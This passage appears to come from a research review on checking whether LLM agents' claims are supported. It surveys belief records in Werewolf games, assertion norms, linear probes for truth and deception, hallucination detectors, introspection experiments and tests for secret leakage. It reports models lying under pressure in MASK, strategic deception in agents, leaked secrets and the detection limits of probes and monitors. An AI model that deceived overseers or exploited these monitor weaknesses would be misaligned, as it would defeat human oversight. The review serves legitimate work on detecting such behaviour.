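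On 400 questions about long conversations, MemIR averaged 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for the best of five other memory systems. Some questions tested whether the system would decline to answer, which is the part of the test closest to avoiding unsupported assertions. MemIR still did badly on these, scoring 37.5 against 25 for the next best. One possible weakness is that the rule requires a link to a passage but doesn't test whether the passage supports the claim. A model that misreads "she might move to Leeds" could store "she moved to Leeds" with a valid link.

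## Can an agent's recorded or stated beliefs serve as the standard?

An agent can have good evidence for a statement and still be insincere. Suppose the buyer's agent announces a limit of 900. The seller's agent thinks this is a bluff but tells the seller, "The buyer's limit is 900." If a party's word about its own budget counts as evidence, the statement is supported, and a checker would flag it only by comparing it with what the seller's agent believed.

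The difficulty in using an agent's beliefs as the standard is finding out what it believed. Outside software can keep a record of beliefs for the agent, the agent can write its own record, or researchers can question it apart from its task. A mismatch between the recorded or stated beliefs and the agent's speech or actions means something different in each case. Researchers also try to read beliefs from activations, which raises separate problems.

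### Beliefs kept by outside software

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* describes software that keeps beliefs for agents playing Werewolf. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves. The other six, the good side, try to vote them out, and some have special powers, such as a witch who can poison one player. For each agent, the program stores the probability that each other player has each role. It updates these after votes, deaths, public claims and other events that the agent could see:

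logit(new) = logit(old) + w × d × c

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), w is the weight of that type of event, d is the direction it points, and c is the credibility of its source. A villager might start with a probability of 3/8 (0.375) that Bob is a werewolf, because three of the eight other players are werewolves. Then someone accuses Bob. With made-up values of w = 1.5, d = 1 and c = 0.8, the logit rises by 1.2, from −0.51 to 0.69, which is a probability of about 0.67. If the accuser's credibility were only 0.2, the probability would rise to about 0.45.

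The researchers set the weights by hand and don't claim that the probabilities are well calibrated. The record therefore shows how one program weighed the evidence, and the language model may weigh it differently. If an agent votes for someone other than the player the record points to, this shows only that its vote departed from the program's assessment. The researchers distinguish harmful deviations, where the agent ignores a useful signal, from justified overrides, where it relies on context the program missed. A deviation can also be strategic, as when a werewolf votes against a teammate to look innocent. The researchers haven't yet counted how many deviations fall into each group.

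Such a record seems more useful for checking statements as a summary of the evidence than as a record of belief. If it lists a 10% chance that Bob is a werewolf and the agent announces that he certainly is, the statement has little support under the program's rules, whatever the model believes.

### Why did agents with belief records win more?

The study covers 1,080 games, all played with one DeepSeek model. In the main comparison, the researchers ran 200 pairs of games, using the same random seed for both games in a pair, and showed agents a summary of their belief record in only one of the two. The good side won 39.0% of games with the summary and 20.5% without it. Witches poisoned 4 players on their own side in the games with the summary and 22 in the games without it.

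Yet the agents' choices matched the record's top suspect only about 21% of the time. This measure covers actions such as votes and poisonings but not speech, so it can't show how often agents accused players they had recorded as innocent. It is also strict, because an agent that used the record to narrow its choice to two suspects and then picked the second would count as a mismatch. Agreement was 37% when only the good side had beliefs and 9% when only the werewolves did. The werewolves' low figure is unsurprising, since their records correctly identify their teammates as werewolves, and werewolves have little reason to attack their teammates.

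The researchers don't credit the content of the beliefs for the extra wins. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it had beliefs, compared with 31.3% when only the werewolves had them. If beliefs had mainly helped their holders find werewolves, the good side should have gained most when it alone had them. The baseline was also imperfect, because agents without beliefs had the same belief-oriented prompt with the content removed, which may have handicapped them. The study didn't test shuffled beliefs, which could have shown whether any text in that part of the prompt would have the same effect, or a prompt designed without beliefs from the start.

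In another experiment, a stronger instruction to follow the record raised agreement only from 25% to 28% and didn't improve the win rate. This may be because the record often had no clear top suspect, and following it more closely in those cases would turn a weak suspicion into a confident vote.

### Beliefs the agent writes itself

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent also wrote a private section called "Internal Beliefs" about its location, its supplies and what the districts needed. The system translated this section into logical rules, and the solver Clingo checked them for contradictions. If Clingo found one, the system identified a minimal set of conflicting statements and explained the conflict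 to the agent, which had up to three attempts to produce a consistent set.

An agent's messages are more suspicious when they conflict with these notes than when they conflict with outside software, because the agent wrote both the notes and the messages. If it records that a district has 5 units of food but tells the other agents that the district has 40, it may be deceiving them, or it may have made a mistake in either place. Agreement is also weak evidence of sincerity, since an agent can write notes that fit what it plans to say.

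The solver checks whether the beliefs are consistent, not whether the agent has evidence for them. An agent could invent a food level for a district that nobody has visited, and the solver would find no contradiction. Even when the solver does find one, the agent may change the wrong statement. Suppose an agent saw 5 units in a district but also wrote down a guess of 40. Deleting the observation would remove the contradiction, as would deleting the guess, unless the solver also has the observation as a fixed fact.

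The extra sections had mixed effects on the agents' performance. GPT-4o did well with or without them, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did worse when written beliefs were added to a section about the other agents' likely plans. These are older models. The main score measured the health of the city's districts, not whether the beliefs or messages were accurate.

### Beliefs obtained by separate questioning

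Researchers can also ask an agent what it believes in a separate call, much as in the MASK benchmark, and keep the answer out of the task. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pauses a simulation before and after important events and questions the agents privately. In its example, agents based on GPT-4o play doctors treating a child who develops severe obsessive behaviour soon after an infection. Medical specialists disagree about whether an infection can cause such symptoms.

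Asking for reasons can reveal a belief that is sincere but poorly supported. The neurologist agent kept citing a 2008 study as evidence against an infectious cause, although the study didn't support that conclusion. A consistency check would probably have missed this, because the agent's position was stable and it gave a reason for it.

The agent's answers also depended on how the question was asked. After the fifteenth appointment, the paediatrician agent answered "neutral" when the researchers asked for its position on an infectious cause and gave it three options. When they asked it to name its top diagnosis first and then give its position on that diagnosis, it answered "believes", though nothing else in the simulation had changed. The two formats ask slightly different things, which may explain part of the difference, but a checker's verdict on the same statement would have depended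 on which format it used. This was a single simulated case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou et al., 2026) compared private answers with public statements on a larger scale. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs three of them argued for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer. Across six models, these agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns where they had already heard it, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%.

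Agents that privately kept the true answer endorsed the false one in only 2.3% of their turns. Most of the gap between private answers and statements came from agents that had privately accepted the false answer but ignored the claim or hedged when they spoke. Comparing statements with beliefs would catch few of these cases, because the agents hadn't clearly asserted anything that conflicted with their private answers.

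Some apparent mismatches between an agent's public statements and its private beliefs may be due to timing. In 7.4% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had publicly rejected the claim. But the private question came at the end of the round, so a later speaker could have changed the agent's mind. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) shortens this delay in Werewolf by measuring observers' beliefs before and after each accusation.

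When Huang and colleagues asked specifically for the agent's own view, 86.4% of the false private answers stayed false, which suggests that most were not just summaries of the discussion. An agent that repeated such an answer would therefore probably pass a belief check, even if its only evidence was what the other agents had said.

### Do reported beliefs explain what agents do?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' reported beliefs account for their decisions. The models read medical cases and said how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate context, they chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

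If a model's reported probability contains all its information about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis should add none. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients but diagnoses 20 of them as ill, and those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The diagnoses must reflect information that the reported probability left out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, to different degrees. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' reports were therefore imperfect but fairly good summaries. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model held the belief it reported, because a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

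*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable answer. It tests whether a single number representing a model's underlying belief can predict the model's answers to several different questions, and concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, at least in the settings studied. This is compatible with the medical results, since an imperfect summary can still predict behaviour well. The conclusion also suggests that a mismatch deserves more attention when it comes from a capable model, whose answers are more likely to reflect one underlying belief.

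### Reading beliefs from a transcript

A checker often has only the transcript and has to infer what the agents believed from what they wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested this kind of inference with 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each agent had a private table showing how many points it could earn on each of five issues. Afterwards, the researchers asked for the partner's top priority, and 51.2% of the answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guesses. Average stated confidence was almost the same for right answers (0.537) as for wrong ones (0.520).

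The researchers also asked each agent what its partner believed the agent's own top priority was. These predictions matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Even if the agents predicted every correct belief, they must also have predicted a mistaken one in at least 21% of all cases.

Li and colleagues suggest that both answers come from the shared transcript. Suppose a candidate's agent argues at length about salary, but its private table gives more points for holidays. The employer's agent will probably conclude that salary matters most, and the candidate's agent can predict this by rereading its own messages. The same model answered all the questions for both sides, so the answers may also have agreed more because both sides read the text in the same way.

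Several LLM judges may agree about what an agent believes because they read the same misleading transcript in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that they have found the agent's private view.

Readers can also project their own preferences onto an agent. Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to an outside reader with its own points table. From the same words and offers, the reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's, and 51.6% when its priorities were reversed. They also warn that the answers may differ from what drove the agents' moves during the negotiation.

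### Should agents say what they believe or what their evidence justifies?

Even a perfect record of an agent's beliefs would leave open whether belief is the right standard. Philosophers have proposed several rules, or norms, for when a person may assert something. The belief norm permits only what the speaker believes, and the justification norm permits only what the speaker has proper justification for. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, note that the two norms echo Paul Grice's advice on conversation, which warns speakers against saying both what they believe to be false and what they lack adequate evidence for. The norms disagree in cases like these:

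| Case | Belief norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent guesses that the limit is 900, believes it and says so | Permitted | Not permitted |
| A stock tool shows 12 units, and the agent reports 12 but doubts the tool for no good reason | Not permitted | Permitted |
| An agent repeats a false answer after other agents have convinced it | Permitted | Permitted only if their word counts as adequate evidence |

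The belief norm draws support from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet it is absurd to say. Moore argued that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the speaker implies by asserting the first.

A case about a glass skywalk supports the justification norm. A woman has seen the inspection results and crossed the skywalk safely many times, but she still expects the glass to give way. Zheng and colleagues use Jennifer Lackey's account, on which a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. The woman may therefore say that the skywalk is safe, although she doesn't believe it. The belief norm would let her say that it is unsafe,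 against all her evidence. Fileva and Brakel argue that being divided in this way can sometimes be rational, because the skywalk's dangerous appearance sustains her doubt without undermining the evidence.

Timothy Williamson defends a stricter rule, that people should assert only what they know. A false statement breaks this rule even if the speaker had excellent evidence for it.

Zheng and colleagues also tested which norm language models attribute to speakers. They described a woman called Robin in 12 situations that varied the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and whether she was making a sincere assertion. Twelve models rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences. The ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku models fitted the belief norm better than the justification norm. The K2 models' ratings fitted both norms equally well when the models reasoned before answering. In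 a situation like the skywalk case, nearly all the models treated "it is not safe" as something Robin might say.

The models were less consistent when they had to interpret a sentence like Moore's. Many had given Robin almost no chance of saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that" in the skywalk situation. But when the researchers gave them the sentence and asked which situation she might be in, the same models accepted the skywalk situation. These mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering. The researchers conclude that models recall rules about the paradox instead of working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say.

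The ratings are weak evidence about how agents choose their own statements. Robin might well say the skywalk is unsafe, because frightened people say such things, and a model can predict this without judging that she should say it. The experiment also didn't examine models reporting on their own work.

The justification norm seems the better main standard for checking agents, because the evidence is usually in the log, while a belief has to be inferred from answers that can change with the question. The belief norm would also excuse any falsehood that an agent sincerely accepted from others. But a checker that ignored beliefs would pass an agent that reported a test result while privately suspecting that the test was broken. So it makes sense to check beliefs as well and to report any mismatch with the agent's statements separately, as a sign of possible insincerity.

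An agent with such a doubt can satisfy both norms by asserting only what it observed and believes. For example, it can say, "The test tool reported a pass, but it finished in under a second, so I doubt that it ran everything." This is more useful to the reader than "The tests pass, but I don't believe they do," which has the same problem as Moore's sentence.

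## Do a model's activations show that a statement lacks support?

An agent's answers about its beliefs can change with the wording of the question, so researchers also look for signs of belief, doubt and deception in the model's activations. Many of them use linear probes, which are easy to train and take very little compute to run. It is harder to know what a probe has found, because that depends on how the researchers labelled their examples. Most have labelled something other than lack of support.

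### How does a linear probe work?

A model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each. To build a probe, researchers pick one layer and one token, such as the full stop at the end of a statement, and treat the numbers there as a vector h. They collect h for many statements and label each statement 1 or 0, for example 1 for false and 0 for true. A computer then searches for a weight for each number (together, the vector w) and a constant b that make

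p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

close to 1 for the statements labelled 1 and close to 0 for the rest. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

A simpler way to find w is to subtract the average activations of true statements from those of false ones. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and two false statements gave (3, 1) and (3, 3) while two true ones gave (1, 0) and (1, 2). The false statements average (3, 2) and the true ones (1, 1), so w is (2, 1). Setting b to −5.5 makes p equal 0.5 at the midpoint between the averages, (2, 1.5). A new statement with activations (3, 2) then gets 2×3 + 1×2 − 5.5 = 2.5, so p is about 0.92 and the probe classes it as false.

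Suppose the first number tracks falsehood but the second tracks only how formal the writing is. The false training statements happened to be a little more formal, so the probe gives formality some weight. A true but very formal statement at (1, 5) gets 2×1 + 1×5 − 5.5 = 1.5, or a score of 0.82, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe classified all four training statements correctly, so we couldn't have found this problem from the training data.

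### Four things a score could mean

Suppose a probe gives a high score when the camera seller's agent writes "You can pay 900." At least four explanations are possible.

| What the probe may detect | In the camera case | Labels that would train such a probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the claim as false | It takes the limit to be 700 | Whether the model rejects the claim when asked neutrally |
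| The model intends to deceive | It takes the limit to be 700 and wants the listener to believe 900 | Whether it makes the claim in order to mislead, despite rejecting it |
| The model is unsure | It has no settled figure | Whether its answers vary or are often wrong |
| The context gives no evidence | No message, file or tool result bears on the limit | Whether the context backs the claim |

Only the last of these is lack of support. A sincere guess lacks support but would show none of the other three, and an agent may doubt a figure that a reliable tool has just returned. But these signals often occur together, so a probe trained on one may respond to another. A probe can detect missing evidence only if the activations represent that it is missing.

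### Probes for truth

The early studies labelled statements by whether they were true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. They recorded two models' activations on these sentences, then trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to classify the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth.

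Accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with LLaMA-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few worked examples, gave 54%. A classifier that read the same sentences as encoded by BERT, an older language model, also reached 54%, which suggests that the wording alone didn't reveal the answers.

The labels in Azaria and Mitchell's data record whether a statement is true, regardless of whether anything in the context supports it. Despite the paper's title, they don't record lying. Azaria and Mitchell distinguish their work from studies that compare a summary with its source article.

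Later critics found that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth. That something may have been the probability of the text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this with sentences where truth and probability diverge. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about translations from Spanish, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to a statement correlated with its truth at −0.89.

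Probes that had learned to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some such sentences. By contrast, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", judged Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, which a shared topic can hardly explain. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a later truth probe by Bürger and colleagues that was 94% accurate on unambiguous statements in Llama-3-8B.

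A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that look for hazards on building sites, notes that probe accuracy shows only that information is linearly available. Researchers usually test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations while a model judged false statements, and subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as true with the same confidence as it treats a true one, or the reverse.

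In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction found by subtracting averages, as in the worked example, had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. The direction from logistic regression had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that it has found what the model relies on.

A direction's causal effect doesn't establish what the direction represents. The direction that separated likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the same model, though it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark also say they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple statements. This limitation matters for checking agents, because there is no common belief about one buyer's budget or one customer's refund.

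### Falsehood and deception

The MASK benchmark labels lies separately from mistakes by comparing what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. For each of the 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues ask the model neutrally three times about a fact, such as the US poverty rate, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief about the fact and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

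Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The prompts were meant to elicit lies, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A probe trained on factual errors could therefore miss many lies told by a well-informed model.

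MASK's automatic labels matched hand labels 86.4% of the time, so a probe trained on them would inherit some mistakes. The pressure to lie is also visible in MASK's text, so a probe might detect the pressure rather than the lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B a question plainly, then again with an instruction to lie. They saw parts of the false answer forming inside the model before its reply began, but a probe trained to separate these two conditions might only recognise the instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues remove this shortcut by comparing two models that deny the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure.

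In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used linear probes to detect strategic deception, and *AgentDecept* (2026) applies such probes to agents with tools. It labels falsification, concealment and equivocation separately, based on judgments of what the agents did. For falsification, the AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification. This fell to 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

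These probes read the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from a Gemini agent. The researchers used GLM because outsiders can't see Gemini's activations. This partly answers the objection that probes need access to the model that wrote the text. However, GLM's activations can show only how another model processes the transcript, not what Gemini believed or intended. This may matter less when checking for lack of support, since a second model given the same context could also detect that the evidence is missing.

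### Doubt and unfamiliar names

A model's uncertainty is another possible sign of an unsupported claim. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted an athlete, film, song or city as known if the model Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as Wilson Brown, a made-up player.

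These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the smaller version of Gemma 2 refused nearly every question about unknown entities, and could also refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

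A model can have evidence about a name it doesn't recognize, though. An airline's agent may be helping a customer called Wilson Brown, who appears nowhere in the model's training data but whose booking the agent has just read. The "unknown" feature might well be active while the agent correctly reports his flight. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises the related objection that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether what it says is true.

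Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicted wrong answers before the model gave them, with an AUROC of 0.73 in an earlier, smaller Gemma model. In ordinary text, it also responds to statements such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it may track descriptions of uncertainty as well as the model's own uncertainty. The feature might therefore activate when an agent correctly reports an unsolved fault.

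### Probes for invented details

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the probe formula to every token as the model writes, to catch invented names, dates and citations. The researchers had Claude search the web for each such detail and label it unsupported if the search found no adequate evidence, regardless of what the model's context contained.

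The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The method in the last column adds small trained adjustments, called adapters, to the model.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
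| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did well on medicine and mathematics even though their training data covered other material, which suggests that they learned more than the topics in that data. Answer length mattered more than subject. In a separate experiment, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did.

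The best probe detected 72% of the invented details in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. They also made a model stop answering whenever the probe gave a high score, but they could not meaningfully reduce false answers without losing about half of the correct ones. The labels also contained errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

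Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on the first model's own text. This makes them useful to people who can't see inside the model that wrote the text. But it also suggests that the probes rely largely on what any capable reader could notice, such as an implausible citation, and less on the writing model's internal uncertainty.

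Obeso and colleagues did not train these probes to find statements that contradict the supplied context. If a stock tool returns 12 and an agent reports 21, a web search won't reveal the error. Obeso and colleagues describe earlier work by CH-Wang and colleagues, who labeled generated text by comparing it with its context, such as a summary with its source document. Those labels come closest to measuring support, although an agent's log is harder to judge than one document because it includes corrections and output from unreliable tools.

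### Do probes work on agents that use tools?

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on a model's activations can tell runs where the agent accepted a correct tool result from runs where it accepted a corrupted one. The researchers corrupted some tool results and read the activations just after the first result arrived, before the model wrote anything more. In one of three models, the probe scored 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The researchers put all versions of each problem in the same set, either training or test, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising problems.

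The activations therefore contained a sign of the error, even when the agent went on to use the corrupted value. This is a useful warning, but the labels record whether the tool was right, and some rules still count a claim based on a faulty tool as supported. The probe may also have learned what these particular corruptions look like, and a subtler fault might leave no such sign.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one agent repeatedly press a second agent for a secret that the second agent's operator had told it to keep. A probe read the second agent's activations just before each output and predicted whether that output would contain the secret. On test runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. The AUROC compared only outputs from the same scenario and round of pressure, so the probe couldn't score well just by recognising the situation.

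Most of the probe's advantage over an untrained monitor that read the text came from the labelled data. The monitor scored 0.75, while a simple word-counting classifier, like those used to detect false success, scored 0.96 after training on the same examples as the probe. The probe's scores also didn't reflect the rule that made the disclosure wrong. They typically stayed exactly the same when Raghav replayed the leaking cases with a rule that allowed sharing.

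A probe for support could fail in the same way by detecting that an agent is about to state a price, whether or not the agent has evidence for it. Some other agent studies don't label statements. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for example, predicts whether an agent needs to call a tool and how risky the call is.

A probe that works well on one benchmark may not work well on others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. The best probe at the same position in the text had a median of 0.661.

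A direct test of support would use pairs of contexts that differ only in whether the buyer's agent has written "our limit is 900" or something equally long about the camera. Both contexts end with the seller's agent saying "You can pay 900." Because the statement is the same, a probe must use the context to tell the two apart. Researchers could then try the probe on claims about deliveries or test results, and compare it with a text classifier that reads the same log. None of the agent probes above had labels for whether the context supported the statement in matched pairs like these.

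### Does a report change when the internal state changes?

Agents often describe the basis for their own claims, as in "I'm fairly sure" or "I remember this from the contract". Such a description is better evidence if it depends on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
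- Grounding: if the internal state had been different, the report would have been different too.
- Internality: the model didn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own state, instead of just turning an impulse to say a word into that word.

When a model says it is a language model, the statement may be accurate but ungrounded, because the model learned in training to say so. Lindsey tests grounding with concept injection, which changes the model's state directly. Lindsey records the model's activations when it is asked about a word such as "dust", subtracts its average activations for other words, and adds the resulting vector to its activations in a new conversation. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought. A trial succeeds only if the model says yes, names the concept, and reports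 the injection before using the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It and the other released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Some reports therefore depended on the model's internal state. In one failed trial, the researchers injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm.

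Another experiment shows that a grounded report can still mislead. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model called the word intentional. This second report followed the model's internal state, but the model hadn't chosen the word. Discovering this would take more than the report, such as a log of what the researchers inserted.

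*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials, and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, though Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

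The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. Some correct guesses may also be a side effect of the method, since injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects the injection.

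Qwen also made false claims in the researchers' controls. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. At the settings the researchers relied on, Qwen made such false claims less often than it detected injections, so they still think the effect is real there.

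*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Injection raised the probability of "yes" to questions about introspection by up to 39.1 percentage points, and changed answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2. But answers to confusing questions sometimes shifted more than answers to introspective ones. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a simpler explanation for such results, which is that models detect an anomaly without special access to their own states. It cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input.

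Studies of the mechanism support part of the original claim. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate parts of Gemma 3 27B. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds that intervening on components inside a model changes whether the model reports an injection and where in the text it places the injection.

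Training also affects what models report. Before its final training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of trials where nothing had been injected. In the finished model, removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So a model may deny a state that its activations contain. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an example with a state that its researchers associate with pain. The injected state changed behaviour and remained detectable in the activations, and models could learn to name it without error. But when asked, they reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

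Evidence that doesn't come from injection experiments is also divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some private access to its own state. It also describes a study in which a model's judgments about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models can largely explain why a model seems to know itself best.

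These experiments mostly changed a concept or a feeling-like state, not the evidence behind a claim, so they don't show whether an agent can tell where its information came from. Researchers could test that more directly. If an agent says "I remember this from the contract", they can remove the contract from its context, keep everything else the same and ask again. If the agent still says it remembers the contract, its report doesn't depend on having read it.

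## How can one tell that an agent used information it should not have?

Searching an agent's output for the forbidden fact, such as the limit of 900 in the buyer's private file, is not enough to tell whether the agent used it. A match doesn't show where the figure came from, and an agent can use a fact without stating it.

### Why does searching for the secret fail?

Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "We turned down the same model at 950 last week, but she'd have paid fifty less." The seller's agent can reasonably infer a limit of about 900. If it replies, "You can pay 900," a search for that number would flag the reply anyway.

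*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) shows that matching text can be misleading evidence of leakage. One model played two roles, a proposer who solves a problem and a verifier who checks the solution, and each role had private notes. In one version, a mask stopped the verifier from reading the proposer's notes. A search for short sequences of text that appeared in both roles' writing still gave a leakage rate of 84%, mostly because both roles were working on the same problem and wrote down the same equations. Planting odd strings in the notes failed to detect access when the verifier had it, because the verifier never repeated the strings, even in a version without the mask.

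Information that an agent was told not to use can also affect a text that never mentions it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word didn't appear in any story. But when a second model was shown two stories and a secret word, it correctly picked the story whose writer had been given that word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

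A stronger instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, made most models write about things far removed from it. With "patience" as the word to hide, Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives too fast. The reader chose the wrong story about 75% of the time for Opus, so the secret was still affecting the text. Short jokes did not reveal the word, partly because some models told the same joke whatever the word was. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a judge looking for the secret in the text will miss secrets that affect only features such as length, formatting or style.

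### The counterfactual test

A better test is the counterfactual one from the camera case, which changes only the forbidden fact. Let x be the permitted information, s the forbidden fact, and P(y | x, s) the probability that the agent gives answer y. The answers don't depend on the forbidden fact if

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x, s′)

for every answer y and every pair of possible values s and s′. If the two sides differ for some answer, there is epistemic leakage.

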